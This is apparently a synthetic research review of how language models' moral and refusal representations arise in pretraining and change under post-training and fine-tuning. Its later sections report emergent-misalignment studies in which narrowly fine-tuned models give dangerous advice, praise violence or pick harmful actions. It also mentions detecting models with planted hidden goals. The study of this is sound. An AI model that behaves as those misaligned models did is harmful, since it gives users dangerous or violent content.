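The base direction worked poorly in every model except the one trained only with SFT. Du and colleagues suggest that this model is simply prone to refusing, and that the DPO used for the Instruct model reduced this tendency. But Meta didn't train its Instruct model from that SFT model, so the difference could also come from the SFT data.

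In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of only 0.155 between the base model's precursor of refusal and the final refusal direction, an angle of about 81 degrees. Estimates from two halves of the data agreed almost perfectly, so noise doesn't explain the low value. Over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the precursor settled into the position it held at the end of pretraining. Its cosine with the final refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 throughout, so it wasn't gradually turning into that direction. The refusal direction is therefore mostly a product of post-training.

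This seems to conflict with the results for harmful requests. Tsatsos and Du et al. each computed a direction in Llama-3.1-8B by subtracting the model's representations of harmless prompts from those of harmful ones. Tsatsos's direction turned by no more than 35 degrees between the base and chat models, while Du et al.'s changed almost completely.

The likely reason is that the two studies read the model at different points. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the raw request. Du and colleagues put the request in a chat format and chose the position near the end of the prompt that worked best for controlling refusal. Reblitz-Richardson found that the activity of four chat models varies along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions at the token just before the reply, far fewer than at the words of the request. A chat model settles how to respond at that token. Post-training can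 create a new decision there while information about harm survives at the words of the request.

The difference in position also makes the refusal result for Llama less clear-cut. Du and colleagues took the base direction four tokens from the end of the prompt and the Instruct direction from the last token, and they used different chat formats for the two prompts. These differences may explain part of the low similarity. In Gemma, however, they used the same layer and the last token for both versions, and the base direction still transferred badly.

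### Why recognizing a wrong is not the same as declining a request

A model needs to recognize wrongdoing to predict ordinary text, because novels, court reports and arguments between neighbours continue differently depending on whether someone has done wrong. But the text still continues after a theft, with the arrest or the thief's excuse, so predicting it gives a model almost no practice in refusing harmful requests.

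A model learns to refuse mostly in post-training, where it is trained on requests paired with refusals. To reproduce those refusals, it needs a cue that distinguishes these requests from others, and a representation of harm may be enough. It doesn't need everything it has learned about loyalty, fairness or keeping promises.

In everyday use, too, recognizing a wrong doesn't always call for refusal. An assistant should write a scene in which one friend betrays another if a novelist asks for it, even though betrayal is wrong. It might also decline to recommend a dose of medicine when nobody has done anything wrong. An assistant trained to refuse whenever it recognized a wrong would turn down many reasonable requests.

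Base models already refuse some harmful requests. The base Llama model that Du and colleagues tested refused 21% of them in a simple format with a user and an assistant, possibly because its training text included conversations with chatbots. Its tuned versions refused 98 to 99%.

### Refusal draws on different information in different families

To find out what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson compared matched requests that should receive opposite moral judgments. The experiment swapped only the moral part of the two requests' internal vectors, then measured what fraction of the full effect on moral judgment and on refusal this partial swap reproduced.

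| Model | Effect on judgment | Effect on refusal | What refusal seems to depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.66 | 0.24 | mainly harm |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.85 | broad moral content |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.66 | 0.54 | more than harm, but unclear how much more |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not tested this way | not tested this way | mainly harm, from correlations only |

In OLMo-3, widening the moral part from 3 dimensions to 16 raised the effect on judgment from 0.46 to 0.66, but the effect on refusal stayed at about 0.25. The model evidently held moral information that affected its judgments but had little effect on its refusals. In Llama, the same moral content influenced judgment and refusal about equally, so a new refusal direction can still depend on older moral representations.

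The samples are small, with 42 pairs of requests for OLMo-3 and 19 for Qwen, and a confidence interval for the gap between judgment and refusal in OLMo-3 includes zero. The four models also differ in size, training data and architecture, so the table is better evidence that model families differ than of what causes the difference.

### Features that are new in chat models

If refusal is partly new, other things may be too. Researchers can look for them with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, applied this method to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each text, the crosscoder computes one activation f_j per feature, which both models share, but learns a separate vector for each model:

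h_base ≈ b_base + Σ_j f_j d_j(base)

h_chat ≈ b_chat + Σ_j f_j d_j(chat)

A feature seems to exist only in the chat model if its vector has a length close to zero in the base model but not in the chat model.

Minder and colleagues found that most of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model under the standard training method weren't. That method penalizes the lengths of a feature's base and chat vectors, so when the feature matters only a little in the base model, setting its base vector to zero can give the lowest loss. The base model may also express the same concept through a combination of other features.

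They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active features and puts no direct penalty on length. Most of its chat-only features passed their checks. Many concern the assistant's role: different triggers for refusal, false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and requests for a summary or an answer of a certain length. One responds to unethical content based on stereotypes, so the new features include some moral content. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's message from the reply.

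These features affect what the model writes. Minder and colleagues fed the base model's vectors into the chat model's later layers and measured how much its predictions differed from the normal chat model's. Adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top features removed 50% of this difference near the start of the reply, while adding the less specific half removed 6%. Using the chat model's own vectors only at the message markers removed at least as much as the more specific half did. Much of what tuning adds therefore seems to be located where a reply begins, as the refusal results also suggest.

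The method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different texts. For example, a feature for hostile stereotypes might be an inherited moral concept that now responds mainly to users' requests. Minder and colleagues also studied only the middle layer of a small model. They noticed that the chat model's vectors were longer overall, which suggests that tuning amplified many shared features and added some new ones.

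Results are similar for autoencoders trained only on a base model. Tsatsos cites a test on Mistral-7B in which the base model's features preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for features learned from the chat model. With the first Gemma 2B, however, the base model's features fitted the chat model poorly.

### Transfer between unrelated families

A fixed probe could work on a chat model because all good language models represent morality in the same way, or because the chat model starts from its base model's weights. Testing whether probes transfer between model families helps to separate these explanations. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason about moral scenarios in four steps. For each step, another language model divided 100 points among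 five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The researchers then used a linear probe to predict this division from the reasoning model's internal vectors.

They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction:

KL(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here p is the actual division of points and q is the predicted one. The table compares the probes with two methods that don't use the internal vectors.

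| Model tested | Own probe | Other model's probe | Average division for that step | Equal points for all theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.137 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.189 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.123 | 0.182 | 0.159 | 0.199 |

Applying Llama's probe to Qwen raised the error by 32.5%, and applying Qwen's probe to Llama raised it by 47.6%. Both transferred probes did worse than predicting the average for each step, so these percentages don't mean that half to two-thirds of the performance survived. The transferred probes kept only about 14% of the advantage that Qwen's own probe had over giving every theory equal points, and about 22% of the advantage that Llama's had. Even that may come from the probe's fixed offset, which reflects how popular each theory is on average and requires no information from the other model's vectors.

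Huang and colleagues also chose the best of 81 layers for each transfer, which favored successful transfer. They conclude that the representations are mostly specific to each model. But the two models started from different random weights, so a probe applied unchanged from one to the other could fail even if both represent the same moral concepts.

Shared weights therefore probably make the transfers from base to chat model possible. Tsatsos cites a related finding that supports this. Directions for detecting deliberately planted bad behaviour transferred between models with different hidden goals when the models shared a base, but not when their bases differed.

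### Legal principles that most base models did not show

Transfer also requires the base model to represent the concept. An informal experiment on 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases found that this isn't guaranteed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored how much each ruling relied on five principles: free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism, and privacy or liberty. Several pairs of base and tuned models then read the facts of each case and a question about how the court should rule. The experiment tested whether a linear probe could predict the scores from the last token of the prompt.

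In most of the tuned models, the probe did better than one trained on shuffled scores more than 99% of the time, but in most base models it didn't reliably do better. The Qwen base models were the exception and had more of the expected structure. In Qwen2.5-32B, the probe even did better on the base model than on the tuned one, where its result was indistinguishable from noise.

These probes were refit, so a failure could mean that the information wasn't there. But 49 cases are very few for a probe with thousands of input dimensions, so it could easily miss a weak signal.

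The prompt also gave the tuned models an advantage. It named the five principles and asked for a ruling, so a tuned model is about to generate an answer about which principles matter when it reaches the last token. The base models may not have been answering the question at all, which is also a concern with base Gemma's verdicts. Reading the vectors at the tokens that describe the facts of the case would help show whether the base models lack the principles or just weren't using them at the last token.

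## What later fine-tuning does to moral knowledge

A hospital may fine-tune a chat model on clinical notes, or a software company on code. The data have little to do with morality, but the training changes weights that the model's moral representations depend on. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when training on a new task makes a neural network much worse at something it could do before. The idea goes back to experiments in the late 1980s, in which small networks lost the first task after learning a second.

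The term covers two kinds of loss. A model may lose the representation itself, so that even a refit probe can't find it, or it may keep the representation but stop expressing it, as when a coding model answers an ethics question with a Python script. A test that scores only the answers records a failure in both cases. However, a better prompt or a little more training can bring back knowledge that is only hidden, while erased knowledge has to be learned again.

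### Measuring a representation with noise

The most direct evidence comes from Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo-2 1B. The accuracy of its moral probes barely changes between steps 4,000 and 36,000 of pretraining, so accuracy provides little information about later changes to the representation.

Reblitz-Richardson therefore also measured fragility, or how easily noise breaks a probe. The method trains a probe on clean internal vectors, adds random noise to the test vectors, and increases the noise until accuracy falls below 60%, where guessing gives 50%:

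σ* = the smallest σ at which accuracy on h + ε is below 0.6, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here h is a text's internal vector, and ε is noise with standard deviation σ in every dimension. σ* is the critical noise, and a low σ* means the representation is fragile.

Critical noise can fall even when accuracy without noise stays the same. Suppose every test text lies on the correct side of the probe's boundary, at a distance m from it. The noise shifts each text towards or away from the boundary by a random amount with standard deviation σ, so the probe classifies it correctly with probability Φ(m/σ). This probability falls to 0.6 when m/σ is about 0.25, so the critical noise is about 4m. If fine-tuning halves every distance, the critical noise also halves, but accuracy without noise is still 100%.

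However, critical noise also depends on the length of the vectors. If training makes every vector twice as long, the critical noise doubles, even though the classes overlap just as much as before. This affected the OLMo-2 results, where mean critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, as if the moral representation had become much more fragile. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the vectors in each layer to the same typical size, mean critical noise barely changed, going from 13.8 to 15.0. The flat accuracy curve may therefore reflect a fairly stable representation.

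### Fairy tales, moral slogans and Darwin

Reblitz-Richardson then fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B on three small collections of text. The first contained fables and fairy tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen. The second repeated bare moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong". The third, a control, was writing by Darwin.

The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction to it:

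W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

B has only r columns and A only r rows, so the correction can change the matrix in at most r independent directions. The number α sets the correction's strength. With r = 16, as in this experiment, the correction to a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix has about 65,000 trainable numbers, compared with 4.2 million in the full matrix.

| Training text | Peak probe accuracy | Fragile layers | Mean critical noise |
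|---|---|---|---|
| Fables and fairy tales | 0.74 | 6 of 16 | 7.38 |
| Bare moral statements | 0.75 | 10 of 16 | 5.63 |
| Darwin | 0.75 | 7 of 16 | 6.94 |

Probe accuracy was practically the same in all three cases, so training on moral text raised it no more than training on Darwin's text did. But the representation was most fragile after training on the bare statements. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to the model memorizing the sentence templates. Its training loss fell from 5.5 to 1.0 on the bare statements, but only from 4.3 to 4.0 on the tales. Memorized patterns might separate moral from neutral text by thin margins that a little noise can cross. Training on repetitive statements about something else, such as the hardness of rocks, would show whether the moral content matters.

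The differences in the table are less reliable than they look, because this test used only five noise levels (0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10) and recorded 10 for any layer that never failed. The three means are exactly what we would get if every fragile layer scored 3 and every other layer scored 10. For the bare statements, that is (10 × 3 + 6 × 10) / 16 = 5.63. The contrast between the corpora therefore comes from three or four layers scoring 3 for one corpus and 10 for another, a jump that a tiny change in the model could cause.

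In a later rerun, Reblitz-Richardson calculated the critical noise exactly from the distances to the boundary and corrected for vector size. The bare statements still had the lowest value, 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the two kinds of natural text. The estimated gap between the bare statements and the tales was 0.44, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero. The value for the bare statements was 29 to 37% below the others before the size correction and 22 to 27% below them after it. Reblitz-Richardson writes that the correction removed about two-thirds of the gap, but that figure compares numbers in different units.

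The starting point limits the conclusions more than the noise grid does. The fine-tuning began from a checkpoint only 1,000 steps into pretraining, when the model could already distinguish loaded words such as "betrayed" from neutral ones. The model learned to distinguish lying to protect someone from lying to humiliate someone later, mostly between steps 2,000 and 9,000, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning damages this subtler knowledge. It also can't show how a finished and much larger model would respond.

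### Learning the world's norms at the expense of English ones

Fine-tuning a model on new moral knowledge can interfere with the moral knowledge it already has. Ramezani and Xu fine-tuned GPT-2 on the World Values Survey, which covers 19 moral topics in 55 countries, and a Pew survey, which covers eight topics in 40 countries. They turned each answer into a sentence of the form "A person in [country] believes [topic] is [rating]".

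For each survey, the researchers trained the model three times, holding back a fifth of the country–topic pairs in one run, a fifth of the countries in another and a fifth of the topics in the third. They then correlated the model's estimates for the held-back data with the actual survey averages. They also repeated their earlier comparison with English-speaking online workers, whose ratings had correlated with GPT-2's at 0.80 before the fine-tuning.

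| Survey | Held back | Country estimates, before → after | English-language norms, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | pairs | 0.27 → 0.83 | 0.71 |
| World Values Survey | countries | 0.23 → 0.76 | 0.72 |
| World Values Survey | topics | 0.29 → 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Pew | pairs | 0.20 → 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Pew | countries | 0.06 → 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Pew | topics | −0.15 → 0.73 | 0.61 |

Fine-tuning improved the estimates for countries every time, even for topics missing from the training data, but it also always reduced agreement with the English-speaking workers. The Pew result for new topics is weaker evidence of improvement because only two topics were held back, and ranking those two correctly could produce most of the correlation. A linear fit explained 64% of the variation in the workers' ratings before fine-tuning and 37 to 52% afterwards. The loss was larger with the Pew data, possibly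 because they cover fewer topics.

Some decline is appropriate if the model has learned what people worldwide think about divorce, since English speakers view it differently. But this can't easily explain the whole decline, because the workers mostly rated actions that people judge similarly everywhere, such as killing.

The decline doesn't show that GPT-2 lost its earlier moral knowledge either. The scores depend on the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to endings such as "right" and "wrong". Training on a huge number of survey sentences could change those probabilities even if the model still represented helping and killing very differently. Probing the model's internal vectors before and after the fine-tuning would show whether it lost the knowledge or only the probabilities changed.

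### Moral questions after training on code and maths

Most specialist fine-tuning contains no moral data. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) measured its effects question by question in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, because an average score can hide forgetting. If 15 questions out of 100 go from right to wrong and another 15 go from wrong to right, the average doesn't change.

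Some of those changes are just luck on multiple-choice questions, so the researchers subtracted the number expected from guessing:

forgetting = F − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

F is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies before and after training, and k is the number of options. With four options and 70% accuracy both times, guessing accounts for 3 points, so a raw loss of 15 points becomes 12.

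The closest thing to a moral test in the study is a group of tests that includes questions on moral scenarios, moral disputes, business ethics and jurisprudence, along with tests of truthfulness and safety. The last two columns below divide each loss by the share of questions the model could answer without guessing before fine-tuning.

| Model and training | Lost, group with moral questions | Gained, same group | Share of knowledge lost, same group | Share of knowledge lost, all tests |
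|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 8B (maths) | 19.5 | 4.0 | 54% | 53% |
| Nemotron 7B (code) | 14.2 | 8.6 | 28% | 28% |
| Nemotron 14B (code) | 12.3 | 6.8 | 20% | 21% |
| OpenThinker 7B (mixed reasoning) | 8.6 | 7.2 | 17% | 20% |
| OpenThinker2 32B (mixed reasoning) | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5% | 4% |

The last two columns are nearly identical, so this training seems to affect a model's answers to moral questions about as much as its answers to any others. The maths row probably exaggerates the damage from maths training. Its starting scores match those of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, so it seems to compare a base model that received worked examples with a fine-tuned model that did not.

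Much of the loss is probably in how the models answer. When Harmon and colleagues read individual replies, they found that the coding models often put the answer inside Python code, or gave a number where the test required a letter. In a separate check, other coding models appeared to have forgotten a lot when given an ordinary chat prompt, but most of this apparent loss disappeared when the prompt included worked examples. A correct moral answer counts as forgotten in these figures if the scoring program can't find it.

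### Medical training and training on wrong answers

The evidence from medicine concerns general abilities. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports no catastrophic forgetting on German general-knowledge and reasoning tests after clinical training, and small gains in several cases. *CapTrack* (2026), however, reports that models lost some general abilities after legal and medical fine-tuning, even when they had largely learned the new field.

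*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) measured the skill and moral behaviour of models fine-tuned on code, finance, health and legal data with varying shares of wrong answers. In finance, health and law, moral alignment suffered noticeably only when more than three-quarters of the data was wrong, and mixing correct and incorrect code did not affect it. A specialist dataset with a normal number of mistakes is therefore unlikely to harm a model's moral behaviour much.

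Training a model on moral reasoning does not always improve its moral answers. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* reports that reinforcement learning on moral reasoning lowered Gemma-2-27B's accuracy on 200 ETHICS questions from 78% to 66.5%, though it hardly changed the scores of two smaller models.

### Abilities hidden under a wrapper

Earlier research on forgetting in general reached conflicting conclusions. Harmon and colleagues cite work by Luo and colleagues in which continual fine-tuning lowered scores on a broad knowledge test by about 10%, with larger models forgetting more. When Harmon and colleagues compared widely used models themselves, they found much less forgetting, and usually less in larger models. They also cite Kotha and colleagues, who concluded that fine-tuning mainly changes which task a model infers from a prompt, without erasing its abilities.

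Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied the effects of fine-tuning in very small models whose abilities they knew exactly. In one experiment, they built a transformer that counts how often a certain letter appears in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In the training strings, the difference between the two counts was always the same number, q, so the model could keep its old counting mechanism and add q to the result.

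Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuned models tended to learn a shortcut, an added step they call a "wrapper". Such a model's answers suggest that it has lost the old ability, but a linear probe could still read the old result from its internal vectors. Removing a few weights or neurons could bring the old behaviour back, and further training on some of the original data revived it within a few steps. They also found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple children's stories.

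Tuning seems to have made Gemma-3-4B's verdicts begin to depend on whether an account was sympathetic or condemning. A wrapper over moral knowledge would do the reverse and stop that knowledge from affecting the output. In both cases, tuning changes how the model uses its moral representations more than it changes the representations themselves.

It is unclear how far the result extends to moral judgment, which is much less clearly defined than counting letters. Fast relearning is also weaker evidence of a hidden ability than a successful probe, because a model may relearn a skill quickly using related skills. To rule this out, researchers need to compare the model with a similar one that never had the ability.

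### Bad conduct learned from narrow data

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad outputs, such as code with hidden security flaws, begins to behave badly in unrelated conversations, for example by praising violence or giving dangerous advice. The model should be able to choose the bad option consistently if the training overrode its grasp of right and wrong, but should choose between good and bad conduct at random if the training destroyed that grasp.

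Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, then on the same questions with the right answers. At each stage, they asked the models to choose between harmful and harmless courses of action. The original models never chose the harmful option. The models chose it 92% of the time after training on the wrong answers and 9% of the time after training on the right ones.

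A model that could no longer tell the options apart would have chosen the harmful one about half the time, so the misaligned models must still have distinguished them. Telling them apart may not require much moral understanding, because the options used explicit wording such as "accepting or increasing harm".

The recovery is more informative because correct trivia answers contain almost nothing about morality, so the models can hardly have relearned it from them. The preference for harmless conduct must have drawn on something that the first round of training left in place.

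The models' replies recovered less well. On prompts designed to provoke harmful content, average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.71 after training on the wrong answers to 0.43 after training on the right ones. Only the full-sized model came close to its original level, falling from 0.80 to 0.18. The measure is strict because it counts the worst of ten replies to each prompt.

### Moral self-ratings

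Vaugrante and colleagues also gave the models a moral foundations questionnaire and asked them to describe their own moral leanings. They rescaled the answers so that −0.5 means full agreement with the original model's main leaning on each foundation, 0 means no leaning, and +0.5 means the opposite leaning. The table includes models trained first on insecure code and then on secure code.

| Measure and training | Original | Misaligned | Realigned |
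|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, trivia | −0.17 | 0.09 | −0.30 |
| Self-description, trivia | −0.32 | 0.04 | −0.23 |
| Questionnaire, code | −0.17 | −0.29 | −0.12 |

The researchers see a pattern of inversion, but the averages for the misaligned trivia models are close to zero. A mixture of reversed and unchanged values could produce such an average, and so could partly random answers. Fine-tuning on insecure code instead strengthened the original leaning in the questionnaire scores, even though it also made the models' replies more harmful. The self-ratings are therefore much weaker evidence of an override than the choices between harmful and harmless actions.

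### Restoring five attention heads

Internal measurements can show whether a misaligned model still has what it needs to behave well. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) made three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by training it separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme sports advice. They built on work by Soligo and colleagues, who had found similar misalignment directions in models fine-tuned on different harmful data.

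For each version, Haseeb and Tahir computed a difference-of-means direction from good answers to bad ones. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the misaligned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original along that direction. Of the five heads with the largest effect, three were the same in all three versions. Two random sets of five from the 368 heads would share 0.07 heads on average.

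Finally, they let the misaligned models write answers while replacing the outputs of the top five heads with those of the original model:

| Harmful training data | Misaligned replies | Five top heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The replies remained at least as coherent as before. In two of the three models, restoring five heads removed roughly three-quarters of the bad replies, even though all the other weights were still those of the misaligned model. Most of what the models needed to give acceptable answers must therefore have survived fine-tuning.

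The replacement outputs came from an intact model reading the same text, so they might have supplied some of the missing judgment. The test also used only nine prompts, with 16 replies to each. The medical model remained misaligned in more than a fifth of its replies, so some of the harmful influence must lie outside those five heads.

### The fast recovery that depended on answer length

Quick realignment seems to be good evidence that fine-tuning only covers up good conduct. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how robust this realignment is by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, just 40 safe examples sharply reduced misaligned replies, and another round of risky advice failed to bring them back.

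The researchers then noticed that the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the realigned model misaligned again. The speed of realignment is therefore a poor measure of how much moral knowledge a model has kept, because it depends heavily on answer length, which has no moral content.

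Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of the change. An earlier study had reported that the LoRA correction turns sharply just as a model becomes misaligned. To detect such turns, they compared the correction's weights v at step t with those five steps before and after:

c = cos(v₍ₜ₋₅₎ − vₜ, v₍ₜ₊₅₎ − vₜ)

A value of −1 means training is moving the weights in a straight line, and +1 means it has reversed course. The value spiked around step 200 of the first round, but the spike did not coincide with a rise in misaligned replies. In later rounds the value went up and down whether the model was getting better or worse. These results cast doubt on the proposed warning sign. They have little bearing on moral representations, because the measure tracks the weights of the correction and not the model's response to moral texts.

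A more relevant result is that the misaligned models showed no strong sign of misalignment on a standard test of harmful requests. They gave harmful answers to harmless questions but handled openly harmful requests largely as before. This is hard to explain if the training had erased the distinction between harmful and harmless. A more direct test would be to apply the original model's moral probe, unchanged, to a misaligned model and compare the results with those of a refit probe.
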